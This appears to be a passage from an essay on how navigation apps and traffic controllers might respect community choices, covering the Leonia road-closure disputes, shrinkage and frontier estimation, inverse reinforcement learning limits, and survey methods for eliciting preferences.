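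Neighbouring Englewood was angrier. One resident, who used Leonia's bank, pharmacy and post office, says in News 12 New Jersey's *Leonia road restrictions impact neighboring Englewood drivers*, "We are basically Leonia." Englewood's mayor said he had arranged for Leonia's police to let through anyone who said they were from Englewood. Englewood residents also told CBS News that cars turned away from Leonia were clogging their roads, which Rowe denied. Fort Lee, on the other side, seemed happy to have less traffic, according to Olohan in *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*.

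Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who passed through Leonia on her daily drive home to Edgewater, sued eight days after the closures began, and the state's transport department joined the case. Judge Peter Bariso struck down the ordinances in August because they affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained the state's approval (*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Bariso, 2018). The borough had to take down its signs and, CBS News reports, tell the apps that the streets were open.

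Leonia's council passed revised ordinances that September, and the state's transport commissioner rejected them as invalid on their face. The state's appeals court overruled her in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), because she had not examined the borough's evidence. She then examined it and rejected the ordinances again, and the court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The borough was still relying on a traffic report from 1998 and had no certificate from its engineer. The state's counts did not show that the rush-hour traffic came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge.

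So Leonia's council could speak for the town but lacked the legal power to close the streets. It also may not have understood the alternative. If the state's counts were right, the council had misjudged where its traffic came from, although that is hard to square with Zeigler's report that the closures worked. The council did not knowingly accept the harm to local shops in January, since it had not foreseen what the signs would do. ("Hindsight's 20/20," Zeigler told WNYC.) By September it had heard eight months of complaints and voted for the closures again, which is the best evidence that Leonia chose its quiet streets deliberately.

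### A ban or a delay

Rosa also objected that the closures barely inconvenienced Leonia's residents, who carried yellow tags and could drive where they liked. Olohan reports in *Street fight moves back to court room* that she suggested speed bumps, one-way streets and four-way stops instead. Kelcie Ralph, a planning scholar at Rutgers University, similarly proposed in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) making the streets so slow that waiting for the bridge is quicker.

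Both remedies work because a router that minimises time can account for a town's wishes only by dropping a street from the network or giving it a longer travel time. The table applies each to the 1,000-car example.

| Side street | Cars on main road | Cars on side street | Total driving time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 15 minutes | 500 | 500 | 15,000 |
| Slowed to 18 minutes | 800 | 200 | 18,000 |
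| Closed to through traffic | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Slowing the street leaves 200 cars on it and delays residents by up to three minutes on every trip. Closing it to outsiders removes all the through traffic without inconveniencing residents who drive. A town that slows its own streets therefore gives better evidence that it values the quiet, because its residents accept a delay to get it.

According to *Figuring out a way around Waze* (Grabar, 2017), Los Altos Hills, a wealthy town in Silicon Valley, asked Waze to take three roads off its map, but Waze does not entertain such requests. The town then put up "No Thru Traffic" signs, and Waze stopped sending drivers there, although the residents' reasons had not changed. Menlo Park, also in Silicon Valley, put up the same kind of sign in 2017, even though a police commander told the council that state law did not let it reserve public roads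 for locals. The Almanac reports that a city official thought the signs might look official enough for the apps. A sign with no legal force may therefore be more effective than an honest request.

Newtown, Connecticut, had a lane that normally carried up to 150 vehicles a day. When the nearby interstate was blocked, apps sent 600 drivers down it, some in heavy trucks that got stuck. The town studied the problem for about a year and then made the lane one-way, which restricts residents too. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in its intersections. Jane Macfarlane, who studies traffic at the University of California, says in *You Can Get There From Here*, in Communications of the ACM, that the slower speeds show up in the apps' data and make the apps less likely to choose those roads. Her colleague Ismaeel Babur would prefer apps to account for why someone is on a street, whether to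 get home, get to work or deliver food, but he calls routing by purpose "a much harder problem".

European towns have a more direct way to get their choices into navigation services. Many Italian cities restrict cars in limited-traffic zones, and navigation services already build those limits into their routes, according to *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*. Road authorities can also publish a traffic circulation plan, which classifies roads by the function they want them to serve. POLIS's *Digitising Traffic Circulation Plans* (2024) explains that European Union rules now require navigation services to use such a plan where one exists. POLIS's *Guiding the (Traffic) Flow* notes that they had no such duty until 2022.

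This lets a town designate a street for local access without first making it slow. A router that minimises travel time still has to apply the label by removing the street from its map or adding minutes to it, because its search compares only travel times. In the example, a penalty of three minutes would leave 200 cars on the side street, and a penalty of five would leave none. If the navigation company sets the penalty, it decides how much quiet the town gets.

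### Signals and driverless cars

Adaptive traffic signals can undo a delay that a town chose deliberately. When a navigation app sends more cars down a side street, a controller such as SCATS detects them and gives the street more green time, which shortens the trip and attracts still more cars. If the extra green time cut the trip along the side street from 15 minutes to 14, another 100 of the 1,000 cars would move onto it.

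A council might keep a long red light at the end of a residential road to discourage through traffic. The controller would treat that light as badly timed. With an AI tool such as Google's Green Light, an engineer who knows why the red is long can reject a recommendation to shorten it. That safeguard works only if somebody has written the reason down. Better timing can also help residents. If it cut the fixed part of the main road's journey from ten minutes to eight, 200 cars would leave the side street without any road being closed.

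Driverless taxis, which by 2025 were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, may change whether closing streets or slowing traffic works better. One operator chooses the routes for a whole fleet, so a street closed on its map would be off limits to every car without any police, whereas a human driver can ignore the app. Slowing traffic may work less well, because a taxi travelling empty to its next customer has no passenger to mind the speed bumps, though the operator still loses some use of the car.

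### Harder cases

In Sherman Oaks, a Los Angeles neighbourhood beside one of the busiest freeways in the country, many hillside roads were quiet mainly because few commuters knew about them. Nobody had voted to keep them quiet, and nobody had needed to before navigation apps arrived. The residents lost something real when traffic increased, but the quiet was a hidden function of the roads that the community had not deliberately chosen. It could become a deliberate choice if the city considered the alternative and acted. The cause of the extra traffic is also uncertain, and the city's transport department told WGBH that it could not attribute the increase to any one thing.

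Some residents talked of fighting back by falsely reporting crashes. In Rogers (2014), *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, a Waze spokeswoman says the next ten drivers passing through would cancel out a false report. Planetizen's *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* describes a man who posted invented wrecks and speed traps every rush hour until Waze stopped registering them. People who do this know the alternative and take action, but nobody has authorised them to speak for the street, their false reports conceal the choice, and other people bear most of the burden. It is right for a router to discard such reports, but it would be wrong to treat a council's closure of the same street the same way.

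Richard Close, the president of the Sherman Oaks homeowners' association, admitted to Rogers that he used the app himself to find the fastest way to his office. A driver can do this and still vote, without much inconsistency, for a rule that keeps everyone off the shortcuts, himself included. If he gave them up alone, he would lose several minutes without making any street noticeably quieter, because only a general rule can do that.

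Low-traffic neighbourhoods meet the conditions better than most schemes. A council uses bollards, planters or cameras to stop drivers from cutting through a residential area, while keeping every address reachable by car. Residents who drive must often take a longer route, so they bear part of the inconvenience. English councils can try a scheme under an experimental order, which lasts at most 18 months. During the trial, the scheme is the council's experiment, but if the council makes it permanent after people have lived both with and without it, there is good reason to call it a deliberate choice, provided that the council was willing to drop it.

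In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) examined 90 news stories about traffic caused by navigation apps, more than half of them from Britain. Most measures by local governments succeeded, including these neighbourhoods, while residents' own efforts did much worse. News stories are a rough guide to success, since a reporter may write about a closure before its effects have settled. Schade and colleagues also cite research in which closing streets to through traffic made residents happier and improved relations between neighbours. People on the surrounding main roads may see the closures differently if the traffic moves there.

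In November 2026 Waze began to mark the streets of Har Nof, an ultra-Orthodox neighbourhood of Jerusalem, as closed on the Sabbath. The Yeshiva World's *SHABBOS ROUTES* (2026) reports that the neighbourhood's community administration agreed this with the company after drivers breached the Sabbath barriers. Emergency vehicles may still enter. The administration asked residents to tell relatives and guests not to drive in, so the community gives up something too. The alternative was plain to everyone, and the barriers and signs make the choice public. It is unclear whether the administration can speak for any residents who would like to drive on the Sabbath.

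### Who counts as the community

When a majority chooses for a community, the outvoted residents are still part of it and may want something else. In Pleasanton, California, neighbours disagreed about a plan to partly close an entrance to their housing development. Pleasanton Weekly reports that the plan needed a threshold of support before it could go to the council, and that just over half the people at the meeting seemed to favour it. Supporters said they did not mind having fewer ways in and out if it got rid of dangerous drivers. Others wanted to keep their left turn. A vote like this records how many people object but not how much each would lose. A threshold above one half gives the minority some protection, as does an exemption for the people most affected, such as a carer who visits several times a day.

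Tenants are easier to overlook because a homeowners' association represents owners, who may profit if a quieter street raises the value of their houses. Tenants on the same street hear the same traffic and may pay for the quiet through higher rents. An association that leaves them out does not qualify as a body entitled to make the choice, even if every owner agrees.

Many people can depend on a town where they have no vote, as Leonia's restaurant staff and regular visitors from Englewood do. New Jersey law requires a town to notify its neighbours before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads. In September 2018 Leonia gave that notice and a lawyer for Englewood objected at the council meeting, but the council passed both ordinances. Giving every commuter a vote in every town along the way would be odd, but the council cannot claim to have knowingly accepted the harm to outsiders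 if it never asked what commuters, workers and neighbouring towns would lose. Whether outsiders should have to bear that loss is a separate question.

Capture by wealthy residents is harder to detect, because a captured decision can still meet every formal condition. Leonia's median household income was 23 per cent above the state's, according to Courthouse News, and Los Altos Hills is richer still. In Los Gatos, another Silicon Valley town, 84 per cent of residents' inquiries about cut-through traffic came from the area west of one avenue, according to the Town of Los Gatos' *Discuss the Dynamics of the Summer of 2018 Cut Through Traffic* (2018). Residents there may have been better at making themselves heard, or they may have had the most traffic.

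Traffic counts can help decide between those explanations. If the streets with the most complaints also carry the most through traffic for their width, the complaints are probably a fair guide. If other streets carry as much but their residents haven't complained, the council should consult them before it closes anything, because the diverted cars may well go there. It should also offer the same measures on the same terms to any street with the same problem. If only organised and prosperous streets get closures, the choice is their residents', and a controller has no good reason to treat it as the whole town's.

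## Why behaviour alone cannot separate noise from choice

Leonia's reasons are partly in doubt even with ordinances, court rulings and newspaper stories to consult. A traffic controller normally has only a log of counts and delays, so to respect a town's choices without asking anyone, it has to infer them from what the town does. A long enough log can rule out chance as the explanation for a pattern, but it cannot show whether the town chose the pattern or made a mistake that nobody has corrected.

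### Variation over time and between places

Of the four hypothetical towns with slow crossings, only the one with the loose cable has a delay that varies from day to day. In the towns with the closed school, the side road and the care home, the delay is ten seconds every day.

A controller with records from many such towns can separate day-to-day variation within each town from variation between towns. Let S be the variance of the daily noise, T the variance of the true differences between towns, and n the number of days on record. The variance of the towns' averages is T + S/n. S/n shrinks as n grows, so a gap that persists over a long record is almost certainly real. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of six seconds, an average over 144 days has a standard error of half a second, and chance will almost never produce a gap of ten seconds.

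A pattern that persists can therefore still be waste, even though it isn't random noise. The pause outside the closed school is as steady as the one outside the care home. Even the loose cable adds ten seconds on average, and a longer record will smooth out the daily variation but leave those ten seconds.

Deliberate choices can also make traffic vary, so variation does not prove noise. The streets of Har Nof close one day a week, and Leonia's closures covered nine hours a day. A controller that pooled all hours would treat both as random variation. Adding the hour and the weekday to its model would catch these patterns, but not choices that follow no timetable, such as a town's custom of stopping traffic for funerals.

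### What shrinkage does to small places

Many towns will never have 144 good days on record. With nine days the standard error is two seconds, and an engineer who acted on the raw averages would often be responding to random variation. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each local estimate toward the regional mean. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) explains the method with estimates of how much individual teachers raise test scores. These estimates can be right on average and still be too noisy to guide decisions, because each is based on a small sample.

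The shrunken estimate is

regional mean + w × (local average − regional mean), where w = T / (T + S/n).

The weight w is the share of the variation in the towns' averages that comes from true differences between the towns. *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2023) gives the same ratio in different notation and states that the common versions of the method are guaranteed to improve precision only under strict assumptions.

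Suppose T is 4 and S is 36. With nine days of data, S/n is 4 and w is 0.5, so a crossing that is truly six seconds slower than the regional mean will appear three seconds slower on average. With 36 days, w rises to 0.8 and the average estimate rises to 4.8 seconds.

With nine days of data, shrinkage cuts the average squared error across all the towns from 4 to 2. For the town with the six-second difference, however, it raises the expected squared error from 4 to 10, because it makes the estimate three seconds too low on average. The raw average has a lower expected squared error for any town that truly differs from the mean by more than about 3.5 seconds.

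Small communities lose the most because they have the least data. A village with four usable days gets a weight of 0.31, which reduces six seconds to less than two, while a city with 144 days keeps 5.6 of the six. The village's daily figures are also likely to be noisier, since each averages over fewer people, and that lowers the weight further. If nearly every other town uses the standard setting, T will also be small, and the controller will pull the few exceptions even closer to that setting. With T at 1 and nine days of data, the six seconds become 1.2.

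The regional mean need not be the target. *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026) examines how much each place should borrow from its neighbours, and which neighbours should count. The answer can affect funding, since the United States distributes federal school money using small-area poverty estimates for more than 13,000 districts. A town with a care home on its main road would lose less if the engineer compared it with similar towns, but somebody would first have to know that care homes matter.

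Shrinkage corrects only for noise. As the record grows, w approaches 1 and the estimate keeps nearly all of every lasting difference, including the ten seconds for the school that closed.

### Counting difference as waste, and waste as difference

Stochastic frontier analysis is an attempt to measure the waste itself. It estimates a frontier, the best performance attainable with given resources, and splits each unit's distance from it into two parts:

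gap = v + u

Here v is random error, which can be positive or negative, and u is inefficiency, which cannot be negative. If all the gaps came from random error, they would spread evenly on both sides of the frontier. Inefficiency stretches the spread on one side, and the analyst uses that asymmetry to estimate how large the inefficiency is.

Suppose the random error at a set of crossings has a standard deviation of three seconds, and inefficiency follows the positive half of a bell curve whose standard deviation is four. For a crossing ten seconds slower than the frontier, the standard formula gives an expected inefficiency of about 6.4 seconds and treats the other 3.6 as random error. It has no third term for a delay that people voted for. The split also depends on the assumed shapes of the two curves. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) offers a way to test how far conclusions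 hold when those assumptions are weakened, but it leaves for future research the case in which part of the inefficiency persists from year to year.

A dispute over health care shows why that case is the one that matters here. In 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked the health systems of 191 countries by efficiency. One of its measures was healthy life expectancy, given each country's health spending and schooling. Its researchers used data for 1993 to 1997 to estimate a constant for each country, representing how well it did year after year with the resources it had. They treated the country with the highest constant as fully efficient and every other country's distance below it as inefficiency.

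The economist William Greene (2003), in *Distinguishing Between Heterogeneity and Inefficiency*, objected that this method counts every lasting difference between countries as waste. In these data, 99.8 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of healthy life expectancy lay between countries rather than within them over time. When Greene added measures of income, inequality, tropical location and other national circumstances, average inefficiency fell from 0.229 to 0.183, or from a shortfall of roughly 20 per cent to 17 per cent. The rankings changed much more. Oman dropped from 1st to 27th and San Marino from 5th to 57th, while the United States rose from 72nd to 22nd.

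Measuring circumstances does not settle the matter, because someone has to decide what counts as a circumstance. One of Greene's measures was government effectiveness. A badly run government may be a condition a health system has to work under, or it may be the inefficiency the study set out to find.

Greene also tried models that allow for unmeasured differences between countries. When each country could have its own relationship between resources and health, average inefficiency fell from 0.222 to 0.025, and the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones. Greene (2002) had found much the same in *Fixed and Random Effects in Stochastic Frontier Models*, using a simpler model that gives each country its own frontier and treats departures from it as inefficiency only if they can change from year to year. For 140 countries, its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.1 with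 those from the WHO's kind of model.

These alternatives reverse the WHO's assumption. A country that wastes the same amount every year looks efficient, because the model treats the waste as a fixed trait of the country. Greene acknowledged this and suspected that the right division lay somewhere between the two extremes, adding, "There is no perfect way to disentangle them based on observed data."

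If a road agency applied the WHO's method to the three towns with steady pauses, it would count ten seconds of inefficiency in each. That is right for the closed school but wrong for the side road and the care home. The model with a separate frontier for each place would count no inefficiency in any of them, which is wrong for the school. More days of data would not help the agency choose between the methods, because both fit a steady ten seconds equally well.

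### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The problem extends well beyond averages and frontiers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions and includes all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

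Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner leads from those goals to that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the goals and always produces that behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

Suppose a town has kept a slow signal for years. At least four accounts of the town fit that record.

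| What the town wants | How it pursues what it wants | What serving that goal would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Frail residents get across in time | Competently | Keep the pause |
| The fastest drive through town | Never reviews old settings | Remove the pause |
| Nothing in particular | Leaves every setting as it is | Either will do |
| Frail residents fail to get across | Always does the opposite of what would help | Remove the pause |

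The last account is absurd, but it fits the record exactly as well as the first. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and planner together. "Leaves every setting as it is" takes hardly any code beyond a description of the behaviour, so it is among the simplest accounts. The absurd account reverses both the goal and the planner of the sensible one, which adds very little code, so the two are about equally simple.

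They also conjecture, but have not proved, that a sensible account will usually be longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify in detail when and how badly people err. All these comparisons also depend on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest. But an engineer would already need to know the sensible account to design such a language.

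People do infer each other's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People did not get these beliefs from observation alone. For example, nobody believes that a town wants to strand its frail residents. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, conclude that a machine cannot learn values from behaviour unless people label some examples for it. Here, an engineer could mark some pauses as deliberate and others as forgotten.

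The theorem shows that every inference about a town's wishes includes an assumption about how towns make mistakes, and that this assumption cannot be derived from the log. It does not rule out inferring those wishes.

### Assuming how people go wrong

One response is to state that assumption openly. The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a simulated person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from a sequence of moves, allowing for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Even with the kinds of error fixed in advance, a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

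*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that people's errors can reveal extra information about their goals if the model describes those errors correctly. It also finds that wrongly assuming that people are rational can produce worse guesses about those goals than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

How sure a controller can be that a long-standing signal pause is deliberate depends on how often towns remove useless ones, which the signal's log doesn't record. Suppose a controller finds a pause that has lasted eight years and starts by considering it equally likely to be deliberate or useless. It assumes that towns always keep deliberate pauses and have a 30 per cent chance each year of noticing and removing a useless one. A useless pause would then have only a 6 per cent chance of lasting eight years, so the controller becomes 95 per cent sure that the town wants this one. If the yearly chance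 of removal is in fact 2 per cent, 85 per cent of useless pauses last that long, and the controller should be only 54 per cent sure.

An engineer could estimate that number by asking towns about a sample of their old pauses. But knowing how people err also carries a risk. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommenders designed only to keep people watching. The recommender that started with information about viewers' weaknesses served them worse at first than the one that started with information about their preferences. Similarly, a controller with data on which towns never check their settings could use it to cut pauses where no one would complain.

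### Asking for comparisons

Another response is to collect evidence other than everyday behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study what a machine can learn when people pick the better of two short sequences of events. Most earlier work assumed that people choose the sequence with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the sequence that departs less from the best possible decisions. They prove that if people choose this way, unlimited comparisons will identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Under the older assumption, even unlimited comparisons can fail to do this.

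Their model also predicted real people's choices better in an experiment with a simple grid-world task. This improves on watching behaviour alone, but it still relies on an assumption about people. The proof holds only if they compare sequences in the way the model assumes, which includes being able to recognise a good decision. A resident comparing two recordings of a junction may not know that the pause in one of them clears a side road two streets away. Surveys of whole communities raise further problems.

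### Perfect planners leave a gap too

Economists and computer scientists also know of an ambiguity that remains even when people make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it across both fields. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, then another reward function fits the same behaviour perfectly:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

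Here β is the weight on next year relative to this one, and h can be any function of the situation. The choice of h can reverse the conclusion about whether a town wants its slow signal.

Let β be 0.9, so that a benefit of 1 every year for ever is worth 10 today. The town can keep the pause or remove it for good. In one reading, the pause is worth 1 a year and removing it costs nothing. If h is 20 while the pause is in place and 0 once it has gone, we get the other reading, in which the pause is a nuisance worth −1 a year, but removing it would cost 20 in engineers' fees and council time.

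| | The town likes the pause | The town dislikes the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each year with the pause | +1 | −1 |
| One-off effect of removing it | 0 | −20 |
| Total if the town keeps it for ever | +10 | −10 |
| Total if the town removes it now | 0 | −20 |
| Advantage of keeping it | 10 | 10 |

A rational town keeps the pause in both cases and prefers keeping it by the same margin, so even its occasional lapses would follow the same pattern. Yet the pause is a chosen difference in the first case and lasting waste in the second, where the town would remove it if it could afford to. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this kind of ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data is.

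Analysts usually get a single answer by fixing the value of one action in advance, for example by assuming that removal costs nothing. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this kind of step as selecting one of the reward functions that fit equally well. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model will still match past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

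Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for the standard models the ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred goals are used only in the setting where the machine learned them, but they find no such guarantee for new settings. They also show that a slight error about how heavily people discount the future can lead to very large errors about what those people want.

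Inference from behaviour can work well when the setting stays much the same. According to Rawat and Rust, Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Engineers can learn a great deal from those trips about how drivers weigh traffic, distance and scenery, but nothing about what households along the route would give up to have fewer cars. A controller deciding whether to remove a pause also has a harder task than recommending a route, because removing the pause would change the setting itself.

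Both readings of the slow signal lead to some of the same predictions, such as that the town would still keep the pause if removing it became more expensive. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that observing the same person in two different enough environments can identify that person's rewards up to a constant. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the idea to groups, where an observer can discard a candidate goal if it explains what someone does in one group but not in another. Some doubt can remain when people care about each other's welfare, as the voters who accepted a slower drive for the care home's sake did.

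These results assume that the observer knows how people turn goals into actions. When that is also unknown, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, observing behaviour in more environments does not necessarily help. In practice, the results still suggest changing something and seeing how the town responds.

### Evidence that could break the tie

The easiest change is to provide information. An engineer can write to the council that the pause adds ten seconds per vehicle and ask whether it still wants the pause. A town that had forgotten the pause will probably remove it, and one that chose it will probably explain why. No reply is weak evidence either way, since the council may not have read the letter. Even if the town changes its practice, the change may not last, as Leibenstein's advisers found when factories went back to their old methods.

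A free alternative is more revealing. If the agency offers to reprogram the signal at no charge, we can distinguish the two readings in the table, because a town that likes the pause will decline and a town that was put off by the cost will accept. The agency could also offer a sensor that holds the traffic only while somebody is still crossing. A town that accepts the sensor wanted a safe crossing and had no attachment to the pause itself. However, these tests are not independent. A council that ignores letters will ignore offers too, so a second silence adds little evidence.

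Offering the town money to give up the pause can show how much it cares about keeping it. If the town turns down $2,000 a year but would accept $6,000, the pause is worth between $2,000 and $6,000 a year to whoever made the decision. That amount depends on wealth as well as attachment, because a rich town can refuse a sum that a poor one needs.

A stated rule can link a delay to its reason. If the extra ten seconds first appear in the log in the week after a vote, the vote very probably explains them, but it doesn't if they appear three years earlier. The date of the vote also shows how old the reason is, which would have shown that the pause for the closed school was outdated.

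All of these responses are also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce any of them. They are informative only if we assume that a town will usually make an improvement it wants once it learns that the improvement has no drawbacks. This is a much weaker assumption than that every lasting delay is waste, or that none is.

None of these four tests is reliable when an inefficiency has a hidden function, because people cannot defend an effect they don't know about. The town whose pause clears a side road might accept the free reprogramming and then find its drivers stuck at the junction. Removing the pause for a trial period and counting traffic would reveal the effect.

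A trial also shows whether people resist the removal. Leonia's council passed its closures again after a court had struck them down, and farmers on Sulawesi took the gates off the government's irrigation boxes. A householder who cancels a thermostat adjustment is resisting on a smaller scale. But people sometimes resist only out of habit, and those with most to lose may not resist at all. A care-home resident who can no longer cross the road in time may simply stop going out. The log will then record fewer button presses, which a controller could easily treat as a sign that fewer people need the crossing.

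## Asking communities what they prefer

A care-home resident who has stopped going out does not appear in a traffic signal's log, but an interviewer can ask her about the crossing. She can also give her reasons, which a record of her behaviour would not show. But answers depend on how the question is worded and who agrees to reply.

### What each method returns

Suppose an engineer wants to know what a town thinks of the ten-second pause at the crossing outside its care home. The cheapest method is a rating survey, in which residents score the crossing from 1 to 4. This measures how satisfied they are, but not what they would give up for a better crossing, and two equally satisfied residents may give different scores.

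The engineer could ask about money instead. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to have something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to go without it. The second figure is usually higher, partly because income limits only the first. A resident with $10 a week to spare cannot offer more than that to keep the pause, but she might refuse $100 a week to give it up. Depending on which figure the engineer asks for, the question assumes either that she has to buy the pause from the drivers or that it is already hers.

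In a discrete choice experiment, people see packages that differ in several ways at once and pick the one they prefer, instead of naming a sum of money. After enough choices, an analyst can estimate how much of one feature people will trade for another.

In group deliberation, people hear evidence, argue and write a joint answer. The first Citizens' Assembly of Esch-sur-Alzette, in Luxembourg, met between March and June 2026. Its members held a consent vote on their recommendations and then ranked them by priority. Such results show a council what people want first, but they don't include a figure that an engineer could enter into a model.

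### The price of a power cut

Suppose an electricity company's customers have four power cuts a year. The company asks 1,000 households whether they would accept a higher bill to have only two. 600 households say yes to an extra $20 a year, and 400 say yes to an extra $40.

The standard tool for analysing such answers is the logit model. It gives each package a score, V = −a × (power cuts) − b × (extra dollars), and assumes that people choose the package with the higher score after some random error. The logarithm of the odds of a yes then equals the difference between the two scores:

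ln(600/400) = 0.405 = 2a − 20b

ln(400/600) = −0.405 = 2a − 40b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 20b = 0.81, so b is about 0.041 and a is about 0.61. The trade-off is a divided by b, so households would pay about $15 a year for one fewer power cut. Real experiments use many more questions, because two answers are just enough to solve for two weights and leave nothing to check the model against.

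If the company has 10,000 customers, two fewer power cuts are worth $300,000 a year to them. Work that prevented those cuts for $250,000 a year would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. But the model also predicts that if each household had to pay $25 for the work, 45 per cent would rather put up with the cuts.

The $15 also depends on how much a dollar matters to the people who answer. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives a travel example in which income affects only how much people mind paying. Income then changes every willingness to pay in the same proportion, even though people dislike the delay just as much. If people in a poorer town minded power cuts equally but each dollar mattered twice as much to them, the town's figure would be $7.50.

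### Erratic answers and weak preferences

The company now asks the same questions in a second town.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes at $20 | 60% | 55% |
| Say yes at $40 | 40% | 45% |
| Estimated weight on a power cut (a) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Estimated weight on a dollar (b) | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Price of one power cut fewer | $15 | $15 |

Both weights are half as large in the second town. Its people may care less about everything in the survey, or they may care just as much and answer less consistently. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere drew attention to this problem in 1993. Each weight in a logit model is the product of how much people care and a scale factor, which shrinks as their answers become more random, and researchers can't separate the two using the answers alone.

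The price stays the same because the scale factor appears in both weights and cancels when we divide one by the other. As Hess notes, a pure scale effect leaves every willingness to pay unchanged. But a company that compared the raw weights would wrongly conclude that the second town minds power cuts half as much, and might schedule more of them there. Pooling the towns can also mislead, since the standard model assumes that everyone's answers are equally random. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) cites research showing that ignoring differences in randomness can bias the estimates.

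Swait and Louviere proposed comparing whole sets of weights. If the second town cared less only about power cuts, only that weight would fall, and the price would fall with it. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, a difference in scale is enough to explain the gap, and an analyst can test statistically how well that explanation fits. The test doesn't show why the answers are more random.

Asking the same households again would help show whether their answers reflect settled views. If each household in the second town has a settled view, nearly all will repeat their answer to the $20 question a month later. If every household instead has a 55 per cent chance of saying yes each time, only about half will give the same answer twice.

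The company can also include an offer that is better in every way, such as two fewer power cuts and $20 off the bill. The logit weights imply that 27 per cent of the second town would turn it down. A household that reads the question will accept the offer even if it cares little about either feature, so if a quarter refuse, many people are not paying attention. If almost nobody refuses, the even split on the other questions probably reflects hard choices or differing views.

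### Rating streets in Montréal

Rashid Mushkani of the Université de Montréal and several colleagues spent three years asking residents what makes a street welcoming. Their first project, Street Review, began with interviews of 28 people recruited through community organisations. The interviews produced more than 600 descriptions, which the team grouped into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity.

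*Street review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025) describes the next step, in which twelve of the interviewees scored 120 photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 on each criterion. They then discussed their scores in three groups and agreed on joint ones. Average group scores ranged from 1.99 for aesthetics to 2.39 for practicality. Streets that scored well on inclusivity tended to score well on accessibility too (correlation 0.55), but practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated (−0.05). An overall score would therefore depend heavily on the weight given to each criterion.

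The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when two people's scores for the same street are no closer than their scores for different streets. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a longer account of the project, reports that people agreed more about aesthetics than about inclusivity. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven street images by twelve criteria, and their agreement on "inclusive" and "practical" was near zero or negative.

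On all four criteria, the groups' joint scores agreed with each other more than individuals' scores did. This alone does not show that discussion changed minds, because combining several people's scores cancels out some of their differences. If the correlation between single raters is 0.3, the correlation between averages of four raters' scores will be 0.63 even if the raters never discuss them.

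The discussions themselves are better evidence. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that in several cases people reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised their earlier scores, so the joint scores were not simple averages of the individual ones. Some disagreement remained. An engineer who records only an average misses it, and *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) warns that such figures can hide the views of marginalised groups. People may also answer a survey differently after discussion than before it, and their later answers may be better considered but more influenced by whoever spoke most.

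### What a neutral answer means

In the second project, *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), 18 people compared pairs of computer-generated images of imaginary public spaces on criteria such as comfort, safety and inclusivity. They answered with a slider that they could leave in the middle. The team used the answers to retrain the image generator. Then 25 residents compared its new images with those of the original version.

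Mushkani reports that in these 2,100 comparisons, residents preferred the retrained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times (52.4 per cent). The retrained version won a third of all comparisons, but excluding the neutral answers raises its share to 70 per cent, which could be reported as a clear victory.

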